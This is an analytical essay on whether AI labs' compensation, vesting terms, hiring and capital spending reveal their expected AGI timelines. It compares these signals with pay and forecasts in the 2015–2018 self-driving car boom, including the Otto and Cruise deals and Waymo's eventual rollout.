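However, a vesting schedule commits the employee more than the employer. A lab can usually dismiss a researcher and keep the unvested shares, so a lab that expects automation in two years can promise $100 million over four years and expect to pay half. Researchers therefore have more reason than labs to object to slow vesting. Early payment is most likely when researchers doubt they will stay for four years, for whatever reason, and can bargain for better terms.

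### Vesting schedules and cliffs

Many technology companies add a one-year cliff to the usual four-year vesting schedule, so employees who leave within the first year get no equity. In an example from SmartAsset, an employee granted 20,000 shares has earned none after 11 months, 5,000 after 12 and all of them after 48. Anthropic used this pattern for its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. According to Financial Express, a quarter of his options vested after a year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years.

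These terms are too standard to show what timeline a lab expects. A lab might keep them because it expects to need its researchers for four years, or because everyone else uses them and it can dismiss people anyway. Anthropic expects to record its stock-unit expense over an average of 2.1 years, but this isn't a sign of a two-year horizon. Some of its grants are already partly through their vesting schedules, so a company with ordinary four-year vesting could report a similar figure.

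Changes to the standard terms could be more informative. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff, the minimum stay before any shares vest, from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was removing the cliff entirely. New staff still receive their shares over time, although the headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) could suggest that they get them all at once. If someone with $4 million of stock vesting monthly over four years leaves after five months, they now keep about $417,000 instead of nothing. The change makes no difference to what someone who stays all four years receives.

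OpenAI's Fidji Simo said the company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. Researchers who expected AI to replace them soon would value that protection, so this change fits the predictions fairly closely. But competition for staff explains it at least as well. HR Grapevine reported that xAI made a similar change after it struggled to get candidates to interview, partly because of antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok. People involved in hiring there said more candidates accepted offers afterwards.

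Executives negotiate protection against events that could cost them their jobs. If Anthropic dismisses Rao around the time of a takeover, all his unvested equity can vest, a benefit worth an estimated $134 million at the end of 2025. His reported terms include no similar protection if his work is automated.

OpenAI's special awards of August 2025 fit the prediction about retention bonuses better. They ran for two years, and OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. But the awards came a few weeks after Meta's recruiting drive, and a company trying to keep its staff through a bidding war might also choose a two-year term.

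### Conditions in Meta's offers

Wired, as quoted by Siegler, reported immediate vesting only for the first year's shares. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, citing Bloomberg, reported that stock typically depended on performance and could take more than four years to vest. Both reports could be right if some of Meta's shares vested immediately and the rest vested slowly.

By Wired's figures, a recruit with a $300 million four-year package got at least $100 million in the first year. Equal payments would have been $75 million a year, so Meta paid some of the money early. Signing bonuses and compensation for stock lost at the old employer may explain this, since they usually come in the first year. If Meta spread the remaining $200 million evenly over the other three years, about $133 million would come after the summer of 2027. Zuckerberg had spoken of acting as if superintelligence could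 be ready by then, but Meta doesn't seem to have designed these packages for only two years of work.

Performance conditions have a simpler purpose. They let an employer that can't judge a researcher in advance promise a large sum and pay less if the work disappoints. *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* (Field, 2025) reports that one engineer who ignored Meta's approaches suspected the company could use subjective performance measures against its staff. Withholding stock this way differs from a clawback, which takes back pay already delivered. Anthropic has a clawback policy for executives, but it applies when the company has to correct its financial statements.

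OpenAI complained in a blog post that some rival offers expired within hours. A lab that expected AGI soon would be in a hurry, but so would any employer that wanted an answer before OpenAI could make a counter-offer.

### An award with dates in it

In March 2026 Meta gave several executives options that pay off only if its share price at least nearly doubles. *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) reports exercise prices between $1,116.08 and $3,727.12. The shares had just closed at $592.92. At the highest price Meta would be worth over $9 trillion, about six times its value at the time, and each executive's options would be worth about $626 million.

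The deadline for the awards also looks like a forecast. Analytics Insight's *Meta Offers Top Executives Stock Options Under $9 Trillion Valuation Plan* reported that, under the main terms, executives earn the options only if Meta reaches the price targets by February 14, 2028. That date falls within the two to three years Zuckerberg mentioned in July 2025.

But executives who miss the deadline don't lose the options. Meta would release them in instalments until August 2030, and they expire in March 2031. The target also isn't specific to AI. Chen and Yu noted that Meta's awards depend only on market value, while Tesla's awards to Elon Musk also required operational milestones. Recipients of Meta's awards include the heads of finance and law, according to Fortune (2026), so the awards don't measure what Meta would pay for research.

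The options are also cheap for shareholders. If Meta's value rose by $7.5 trillion, the six executives named by Fortune would gain about $3.8 billion on them, or 0.05 percent of the increase. If the price never reached $1,116, the options would pay nothing. Shareholders could therefore approve of the options even if they thought the top target was absurd. SpaceX has promised Musk shares if it reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026). Few investors would take that promise as a prediction that SpaceX will put a million people on Mars.

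### Are the labs hiring as if jobs will soon disappear?

Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as Anthropic's core business plan, but the company has still hired quickly. Its staff grew more than fivefold, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Claude's share of contributions to the company's code reached 90 percent in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

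That growth shows that Anthropic doesn't yet need fewer people, but is only weak evidence against a short timeline. The company's revenue over the past 12 months was $6.6 million per employee. A new hire may add much less than the average, and revenue isn't profit, but someone whose work covers the cost of employing them within a year is worth hiring even if the job lasts only two years. AI that does most of the coding can also make engineers more valuable, as long as the company still needs them for the rest.

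Many of the new employees don't do research. Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to expand its applied AI team fivefold to meet demand for Claude. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that go-to-market roles, which include sales, were increasing quickly at the leading labs. This hiring doesn't rule out short timelines, because a lab that expected to automate research next year would still want people to sell the results.

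Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) gives the best available breakdown of hiring, using data from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Of 1,948 people who joined Anthropic from January to July 2026, 623 (about 32 percent) took technical jobs and 414 (about 21 percent) went into sales. These estimates are rough. The same data put Anthropic's staff at 1,314 at the end of 2024, about 40 percent above the company's own figure, and "technical" covers engineers as well as researchers. The figures don't separate junior researchers from senior ones, so we can't use them to test the prediction that a lab with a short timeline would stop training beginners.

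According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and then deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality. He said its hiring in 2024 had concentrated on senior people from top companies and on theoretical physicists "who learn fast". The senior hires fit a short timeline, but the physicists fit it less well because they needed time to learn the field. Since Amodei attributed the slowdown to quality, slower hiring isn't necessarily a sign that a lab expects automation.

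Sam Altman gave a reason more suggestive of short timelines in early 2026, when he said OpenAI would "dramatically slow down" hiring to avoid mass layoffs. That is sensible for an employer who thinks AI will soon do much of the work. Dagens contrasted his remark with visa filings that showed more than 60 overseas recruits between October and December 2025, up from the previous quarter. But OpenAI hired those people before Altman spoke, so the filings don't show that he failed to follow through.

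OpenAI's hiring plans, reported in March 2026, are harder to reconcile with his remark. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI intended to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. Most of the recruits would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. The plan shows that OpenAI expected more business, but without a figure for research alone, it doesn't show how long the company expected to need human researchers.

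### Why some researchers said no

Researchers see unreleased models, so their choices might reveal what people inside the labs expect. A researcher who thinks AI will take over their job in two years has a strong reason to accept $100 million now, since they may never get another such offer. Taken alone, a refusal is slight evidence against that belief. But the same researcher might turn down the money to have more influence over AGI, or because they expect AGI to benefit their current employer's shares more.

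Some OpenAI staff who turned down Meta thought they would have more impact by staying, according to Briefly's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, which summarised Wired. Of the reasons given for refusing, this is the closest to a belief in AGI, though someone who simply preferred OpenAI's products could give it too. Staff at Thinking Machines Lab cited Alexandr Wang's lack of research experience, doubts about Meta's vision and their wish for autonomy. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* reported that the whole team of 50 declined, but all 50 are unlikely to have had offers, and Meta has disputed the largest reported sums.

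Not all of those refusals lasted. Andrew Tulloch and several others from the founding team later joined Meta. They would have been less likely to change their minds if they had a fixed objection to Meta or firmly believed their own startup would build AGI first, so the startup's prospects and the terms on offer probably mattered more.

Anthropic's staff are better evidence that mission keeps people at a lab. Field cited a report by the investment firm SignalFire, published before Meta's big offers, which found that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. People in the industry attributed Anthropic's low turnover partly to its focus on safety. Someone who joins a lab to make powerful AI safe presumably thinks powerful AI is coming, so mission and belief in AGI are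 hard to separate. But they already showed that belief by joining, so their later refusal of Meta's money is little evidence of how soon they expect AGI.

Wealth also makes offers easier to refuse. One industry source told Field that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers were "post-money", meaning they could already afford to retire. An extra $100 million would change such a person's life much less than a postdoc's, so dislike of an employer or of long hours can outweigh it. The engineer who worried about performance measures was refusing only a few hundred thousand dollars more than he already earned, and he mentioned work-life balance rather than AGI.

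Staying could also be the better financial choice. OpenAI's shares rose from $67 at a sale in May 2023 to $210 at the end of 2024, according to Field's source. Anthropic's rose faster, and the stock units Amodei received in June 2025 were worth more than 15 times as much at the IPO price. At that rate, if a researcher gave up about $6.5 million of unvested Anthropic stock to join Meta that summer, the stock would have been worth $100 million at the IPO, though some of it might still have been unvested.

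Nobody could be sure of that gain in the summer of 2025, but researchers could hope for a large one without expecting AGI. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion in January to more than $5 billion by August. Someone who thought customers would keep buying Claude could have turned down Meta for that reason alone.

Staff holdings at the time are poor evidence of confidence, because Anthropic limited how much people could sell. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, a 2025 buyback that valued the company at $61.5 billion let staff with two years' service sell at most 20 percent of their shares, up to $2 million each. Researchers' choices after the IPO should be more informative. If many leave after their stock vests and they sell it, the shares were probably a large part of why they stayed. If they stay despite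 higher offers from rivals, the company's mission becomes a more likely explanation.

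## What did the pay in the self-driving car boom of 2015–2018 signal?

Engineers on Google's self-driving car project faced the same choice a decade earlier. In late 2015 Google paid some of them millions of dollars at once, and several left within a year. From about 2015 to 2018, technology companies and carmakers competed to hire the few people who knew how to make a car drive itself. Many of those companies expected to run driverless taxis by about 2020. Enough time has passed to check their forecasts, which nobody can yet do for AGI.

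### Google's bonus plan

Google started the car project in 2009 and gave it an unusual pay system the following year. According to Daily Herald's *Supersized payouts fuel departures at Google car project*, some staff received bonuses and equity in the project on top of their salaries. Google set these awards aside for several years, then multiplied their value by a number based on what it thought the whole project was worth. It multiplied one engineer's awards from four years by 16.

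Suppose an engineer received awards of $500,000 a year for four years, or $2 million in all. With a multiplier of 16, Google would owe $32 million. Google had chosen the formula years earlier, when the project was worth little, so a higher valuation in 2015 was enough to raise the payout to $32 million without anyone at Google having to decide that the engineer's work was worth that much.

A valuation also depends on when people expect the product to arrive, so bonuses tied to a valuation are larger when people expect the product too early. Nobody outside Google knows exactly how it valued the project, but suppose it expected the business to be worth $30 billion at launch and discounted future money at 15 percent a year. The project would be worth $14.9 billion today if the launch were five years away, and $7.4 billion if it were ten. With these invented figures, expecting driverless cars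 in five years when they were really ten years away would double every bonus.

Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of the project, received the largest disclosed payout from the plan. In a court filing, Waymo (2017), the company that Google's project became, put his payments at about $120 million. According to an Uber filing quoted by Gizmodo, Google paid about two fifths of the total in December 2015 and the rest in August 2016. For comparison, 9to5Google reported that the entire car project cost $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015.

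According to Uber's account in Courthouse News, Google agreed to the bonus plan after buying two of Levandowski's companies in 2011. If so, part of his bonus may have been a delayed payment for those companies rather than pay for engineering.

The operating expenses of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 14 percent to $6.6 billion in the last quarter of 2015. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, attributed part of the rise to "project milestones in Other Bets established several years ago", and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she meant the car team's pay. The timing of the expense therefore reflected a promise from around 2010 more than anything Google had learned in 2015.

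The payouts made it easier for staff to leave, since some no longer needed the job. Others were frustrated by slow progress, doubted the project's new leader or wanted to start their own companies. Google replaced the plan with a more uniform system in December 2016.

### What Uber, GM and Ford paid

Uber began by hiring 40 people from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh in early 2015, including four faculty members. *This may be Uber’s most controversial move yet* (Kell, 2015) reported that it had offered some of them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Uber had also announced a research partnership with the university, but more than a year later the two had not worked on any projects together, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). NextShark's *Uber Poached Driverless Car Engineers With Six-Figure Bonuses and Double Salaries*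 quotes an anonymous witness saying that Uber took "whole teams of developers".

Prices rose quickly once carmakers joined in. In March 2016 General Motors (GM) agreed to buy Cruise Automation, a startup that investors had last valued at about $90 million. The companies had been discussing an investment but settled on a full purchase in less than six weeks. Fortune (2016) reported a price "north of $1 billion", more than eleven times the earlier valuation.

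Four months later, GM's chief financial officer said the company had paid only $581 million. Both figures can be right. *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation* (Primack, 2016) explained that the lower one left out cash held in escrow, retention packages and earn-outs, which are payments a buyer makes only if the business later meets agreed targets. GM counted anything above $581 million as an employment cost. On that basis, about $420 million of the reported price was pay that Cruise's staff had yet to earn. The Hustle, a business newsletter, reported that Cruise had 40 self-driving experts, which would make that pay roughly $10 million each.

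In August 2016, Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck startup that Levandowski had co-founded about six months earlier. Otto's other co-founder, Lior Ron, told Fortune that the deal was worth 1 percent of Uber, including earn-outs (*Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google*, 2016).

The actual terms came out because Waymo sued Uber for stealing trade secrets. IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* found them in testimony by Uber executive Cameron Poetzscher. Uber had paid $100,000 in cash, apparently to each employee, and promised about 12 million shares if the team met certain milestones. At Uber's 2016 valuation, those shares were worth about $566 million. Levandowski was due 5.31 million of them, but Uber fired him in May 2017 before any had vested. Uber's share price had also fallen by then, and IEEE Spectrum estimated that the remaining shares might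 be worth only $221 million, or less if other staff had left and forfeited theirs.

In May 2017, before Poetzscher's testimony became public, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff’s Motion* (2017) repeated the press figure of about $680 million for Otto's price. Its account of the negotiations is more useful. In January 2016, two weeks before Levandowski resigned from Google, Uber executives were drawing up milestones for his new company. One of them, John Bares, called the list "a high bar for sure" and said the money Levandowski wanted was also a high bar.

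In February 2017, Ford invested $1 billion in Argo AI, a company founded by Bryan Salesky, another former leader of Google's project. That money had to pay for cars, computers and testing as well as engineers, although people often list it beside the other sums.

| Payment | Amount reported | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| Google to Levandowski, 2015 and 2016 | about $120 million | bonus tied to the project's valuation |
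| GM for Cruise, 2016 | over $1 billion | $581 million at closing, the rest mostly conditional |
| Uber for Otto, 2016 | $680 million | about 12 million shares tied to milestones, worth $566 million at the time |
| Ford in Argo AI, 2017 | $1 billion | investment in the company |

In September 2016, Sebastian Thrun, who had started Google's car project, said, "The going rate for talent these days is $10 million" (Stockhouse, 2016). That was far more than an ordinary engineer's pay. The Otto deal gives a similar figure if $680 million is divided among 70 employees, which is $9.7 million each. But on the terms in Poetzscher's testimony, and with the roughly 90 employees that IEEE Spectrum counted, the average was about $6.3 million. Leaving out Levandowski's shares lowers it to about $3.5 million, and all of that depended on milestones.

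### What the companies forecast

Uber's forecasts became more ambitious as it spent more. According to a Fast Company article quoted in Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* (2019), Uber projected in about May 2016 that it would make 13,000 self-driving cars by 2019. Four months later, after buying Otto, it raised the figure to more than 75,000. It also said its cars would no longer need human safety drivers by 2020.

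Uber's projections became public through the Waymo lawsuit. CarsGuide puts the 75,000 cars in 2019, while FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* puts them in 2022. Both report a projection of 13 cities by 2022. CarsGuide adds that Uber was spending $20 million a month on the programme in 2016 and expected driverless cars to be profitable by 2018.

Other companies chose similar dates. Ford and GM confirmed in the summer of 2016 that they planned to run self-driving taxis. Ford's target was 2021, and GM later aimed for 2019. The Hustle counted ten companies that promised to have self-driving cars by 2020.

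### What happened

Uber was the first to give up, handing its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora in December 2020 and investing $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Peers, in *Uber’s Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business*, put Uber's spending over five years at $2.5 billion. After spending that money, Uber had a car that couldn't go more than half a mile without running into a problem.

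Argo AI closed in October 2022. GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop paying for Cruise's robotaxis (Fortune, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024).

Levandowski's headline pay across the two companies was well over $300 million, but he ended up with very little from either. Google won back the whole $120 million, and more, in arbitration, which drove him into bankruptcy. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets (Fortune, 2020).

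Waymo is the exception, having opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Predictions of driverless taxis somewhere by 2020 were therefore right, but the forecasts were wrong about scale. Uber had expected to be in 13 cities by 2022, but Waymo did not reach 14 until September 2026, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

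By late 2026 Waymo was a real transport business. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its fleet is presumably still much smaller than the 75,000 cars in Uber's projection, since that many cars would average only about one ride a day each. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June. Waymo's own data, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

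Waymo's technology works well enough for the public to use every day, but it still has problems. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from the state's motorways after three of them drove into a construction zone, and the company suspended motorway rides in all its markets, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) found that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. Those empty miles cost money and bring in no fares.

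### Sincere beliefs and accurate ones

Pay can at best show that a company believes its own forecast, since a company that spends its own money on a forecast probably means it. The spending doesn't make the forecast any more likely to come true.

Uber seems to have mostly believed its own forecasts. It made them in private presentations as well as public ones, and it was spending $240 million a year trying to meet them. A smaller programme would have been enough if it had only wanted to impress investors. If it did believe the forecasts, its pay offers were an accurate sign that it expected driverless taxis soon, although that expectation was wrong by several years.

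Uber itself may not have believed in the plan. Mind Matters argues in its headline that it didn't. Investors' hopes for Uber's self-driving cars also helped support its $68 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2017), so the company had a motive to sound confident.

The terms of the Otto deal suggest that Uber was less certain than its forecasts implied. If its managers gave the team a 30 percent chance of meeting its milestones, they would have expected to hand over, on average, shares worth about $170 million, plus about $9 million in cash. If they had been sure of success, they would have expected to hand over the full $566 million in shares. Newspapers would have reported $680 million either way. Conditional pay can be very large even when a company has serious doubts, because the company owes it only if things go well.

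Milestones can also make a project look closer to completion than it is. Google's payouts grew as its team reached important milestones, although a commercial service was still years away. A team can reach nine of ten milestones and still have most of the work left if the last one, such as handling construction zones, is much harder than the rest.

Many companies made the same mistake, but their forecasts weren't independent. They hired from the same few places, so Uber's view of the technology came partly from people who had formed theirs at Google or Carnegie Mellon. Each company could also treat the others' spending as a sign that driverless cars were close. If ten companies promise a product by 2020 because they have listened to the same experts and to each other, their promises are much weaker evidence than if each had reached the date separately.

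The engineers' behaviour was in one respect more informative than their pay. Some who left Google in 2016 did so because they were frustrated by the pace of progress. They were among the people best placed to judge the project, yet an outsider who looked only at the bonuses would have concluded that confidence in it was growing.

Lawyers for Waymo and Uber disagreed about what the Otto price meant, even with access to internal emails. Waymo argued that nobody would pay a "remarkable sum" for a company with few assets and no product to sell unless it was buying stolen technology. Uber replied that it had "purchased talent, not technology", and had paid in incentive stock rather than cash. The judge found compelling evidence that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before leaving. If Uber was paying partly for those files, the price overstated how much Uber valued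 his engineering.

### Paying in case the forecast was right

The companies could also have been hedging. A carmaker that thinks driverless taxis are unlikely to arrive may still pay a lot to avoid being left without them if they do.

Suppose a carmaker's managers see a 5 percent chance that robotaxis will wipe out $40 billion of the company's $50 billion value. If owning a self-driving company would save half of that $40 billion, its expected value to the carmaker is 5 percent of $20 billion, or $1 billion. The managers could therefore pay what GM reportedly paid for Cruise while thinking their existing business was 95 percent likely to be safe.

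Uber had even more to lose. A competitor with no drivers to pay could charge much lower fares, and Uber's investors were already counting on it to be a leader in self-driving cars. If their hopes accounted for a tenth of Uber's $68 billion valuation, those hopes were worth $6.8 billion, twelve times as much as Otto's shares. Managers who privately doubted the technology might still have bought Otto to keep investors hopeful.

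The speed of the Cruise deal fits this explanation. GM went from discussing an investment to buying the whole company in under six weeks, and it may have worried that someone else would get Cruise first. Similarly, Poetzscher testified that Uber had at first planned to be Otto's customer and then decided that "we'd rather have these people as employees."

But insurance doesn't explain everything the companies did. GM funded Cruise's robotaxis for more than eight years after the purchase, which is a long time to pay for protection against a risk that managers don't take seriously. When it announced the deal, GM said it would invest significantly in Cruise's team, and Cruise's founder spoke of "rapidly commercializing" the technology. Uber's projection of a profit by 2018 is also hard to reconcile with a purely defensive plan. Most likely, the companies thought driverless taxis were probable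 and also feared that waiting would be a mistake. Nobody can tell from the prices how much each motive contributed.

### How similar is the AI boom?

In both the self-driving car and AI hiring booms, companies did deals with young startups mainly to get their staff, through acquisitions in the first and licence-and-hire deals in the second, and observers divided the price by the number of employees to get a going rate. Pay also jumped faster than the technology improved. Uber offered people at Carnegie Mellon hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2015, and about 18 months later Otto's staff were due several million each on average. Part of that was a reward for founding a company, but self-driving cars had plainly not become ten times closer. The main change was that GM and other rich companies had started to bid.

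The largest difference is revenue. Google's car project had nothing to sell in 2015, and Uber's self-driving unit never had a driverless service, while Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. AI labs can also sell a product that makes mistakes, because customers can check a paragraph or some code before using it. Passengers can't check a car's decisions before it acts on them, so a self-driving company earns almost nothing until its cars are very reliable.

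A self-driving engineer in 2016 added almost no ordinary profit, so the pay was almost entirely a bet on technology that didn't exist yet. For an AI researcher in 2026, ordinary profit could justify the whole offer. That makes the researcher's pay easier to justify than the engineer's was, but a worse guide to beliefs about AGI. Even in the car boom, when pay was a better guide to beliefs, anyone who used it to predict when driverless taxis would operate in 13 cities would have been wrong by about four years.

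Progress in AI is also better measured than progress in self-driving was. By 2015, Google's cars had driven themselves more than a million miles, but a car adds to that total whether or not it is improving. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises only when a new model beats the old best. That is stronger evidence of improvement than anything outsiders had about self-driving cars in 2016. But the index doesn't show how much is left to do, which is what the car companies misjudged.

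One set of failed forecasts is a small sample, and people remember the car boom because its forecasts failed. Google's purchase of Hinton's neural network startup in 2013 was an early case of paying heavily for researchers in a technology that later succeeded. A forecaster who generalized only from cars would wrongly judge that hiring premature too.

Waymo did succeed, but Google's engineers needed about eleven years to go from starting the project to offering the public driverless rides in one city, and almost six more to reach 14. The market hasn't become winner-take-all so far, since Tesla, Zoox and Motional are expanding too. An AI lab could similarly build a system that meets its own definition of AGI close to the date it expected, and then spend years making it reliable enough to do most people's jobs.

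## Do the labs' pay, capital spending and stated timelines agree?

A lab that expected AGI to spread as slowly as Waymo's taxis would plan its spending differently from one that expected it to transform the economy within three years. Researcher pay is poor evidence of which a lab expects, because so many other things affect it. Capital spending, which goes on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is much larger. Leaders have also explained some of it in public, so it's possible to compare their spending with the dates they give.

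### What the leaders expect, and when

Leaders at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all given timelines for what they are building. Dario Amodei gave the fullest account in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Company | What it expects | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | superintelligence, a word the company uses loosely | acting as if it could be ready in two to three years | Zuckerberg, July 2025 |
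| OpenAI | an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | company target |
| Anthropic | a "country of geniuses in a data center" | a "50/50" hunch of one to three years | Amodei, February 2026 |

Amodei uses "a country of geniuses" to mean AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work people do now. He was at least 95 percent sure that it would exist within ten years.

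The dates all fall between early 2027 and early 2029, but Zuckerberg described a planning assumption, OpenAI set itself a target, and Amodei gave a probability. OpenAI's target covers only AI research, which a system might automate before it could do most other jobs.

Amodei thought the technology might not earn a lot of money until one or two years after it exists, or at a stretch five. Even so, he found it hard to imagine that the industry's revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

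Anthropic's chief executive predicted three or perhaps four main competitors, as in cloud computing, because entering the business costs so much. He accepts part of what people read into researcher pay, that AGI is coming and coming soon, but rejects the idea that one company will take the whole market. He joked that his lawyers never want him to use the word "monopoly", so he may have had legal reasons to be careful. Still, if his timeline is evidence of what labs believe, so is this prediction.

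### Pay beside capital spending

If Meta paid fifty researchers $100 million each over four years, they would cost $1.25 billion a year. Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race* (2025) reported that Meta expected capital spending of up to $72 billion in 2025. The researchers' pay would equal 1.7 percent of that maximum. Meta (2026) expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, which would lower the share to about 0.9 percent.

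The proportions look different at the younger labs. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's computing cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The table also includes Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, gave the spending forecast reported in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

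| Company | Capital or computing spending | Pay to set against it | Pay as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | up to $72 billion | $1.25 billion a year for the fifty hypothetical recruits | 1.7% |
| Google, 2026 | $195 billion to $205 billion | $2.7 billion, paid once, for the Character.AI deal | about 1.4% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.59 billion to Microsoft for research | about $6 billion of stock for all staff | 57% |
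| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.2 billion of stock for all staff, excluding stock units | 25% |

The figures for Meta and Google compare the pay of a few star researchers with the spending of an enormous company, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic cover every employee. OpenAI's share is also too high, because the figure for its payments to Microsoft excludes what it spent on computing for customers. Still, staff equity at OpenAI and Anthropic is clearly a large non-cash cost relative to their computing spending.

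Labs' spending is shifting towards computing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion on purchases and leases in the year to September 2027. Its stock-unit expense will be roughly $11 billion a year, or 16 percent of that. OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and $262 billion on everything else, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Even if all $262 billion went to staff, that would be less than a third of the computing budget.

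Pay is also a weaker commitment than a computing contract, because a lab can get out of it more easily. Unvested shares lapse when a lab dismisses someone, but Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed minimums even if it leaves the computers idle. A star researcher's package would therefore be weak evidence of a lab's timeline even if nobody had another explanation for it.

### Meta is insuring against being late

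On a podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg explained Meta's spending by saying that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). If superintelligence proved possible in three years and Meta had built its data centres on the assumption that it would take five, he said, the company would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history.

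Someone can accept this argument without expecting superintelligence in three years. Building early makes sense if:

(chance it comes in three years) × (cost of being late) > (chance it doesn't) × (money wasted)

Suppose building for superintelligence within three years would waste $200 billion if it took longer to arrive, and building too late would cost Meta $1 trillion. Building early has the lower expected loss if the chance of arrival within three years is above about 17 percent. If being late would cost $2 trillion, the threshold falls to about 9 percent. Zuckerberg could therefore build for 2028 while thinking a later date was much more likely, which fits his earlier remark about acting as if superintelligence could be ready soon.

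The waste would probably be smaller than the sum he named. In October 2025 he told investors that Meta's existing business could profitably use "much more compute" than it had, according to Mint. He added that AI recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5 percent that quarter. If Meta could recover half of the $200 billion through better advertising, the 17 percent threshold would fall to 9 percent.

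Meta's most famous spending figure, Zuckerberg's promise to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, is nearly useless as evidence. He made the promise at a White House dinner in early September 2025, and a live microphone then caught him telling Donald Trump that he "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with". Smith reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later explained that the total included business operations as well as data centres.

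Meta's accounts are more convincing. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, or 54 percent of revenue, compared with the 37 percent it expected for 2025 as a whole. The company spent $2.1 billion more than its operations brought in, and its workforce was 15 percent smaller than a year earlier. This is a serious sacrifice for a business that used to produce a lot of spare cash. But Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities, so Zuckerberg could be wrong about the timeline without losing the company.

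### OpenAI's revenue forecast looks too low for its target

If OpenAI builds an automated AI researcher by March 2028, we might expect its revenue to rise sharply soon afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware, a presentation seen by the Financial Times showed revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is less than 1 percent of the $40 trillion at which Anthropic's prospectus values the world's knowledge work.

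The forecast also has growth slowing. OpenAI's revenue rose about 3.5-fold in 2025, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion. The forecast has it rising about 2.8-fold in 2026, then growing by an average of 77 percent a year until 2030. Nothing in those figures suggests that a technology arriving in 2028 will change the business.

One possible reason is that it takes time to turn automated research into products. An AI that designs better AI models can't do a hospital's accounts until someone has built an accounting product and the hospital has agreed to use it. Competition may also pass most of the benefit to customers, as it already has by lowering prices.

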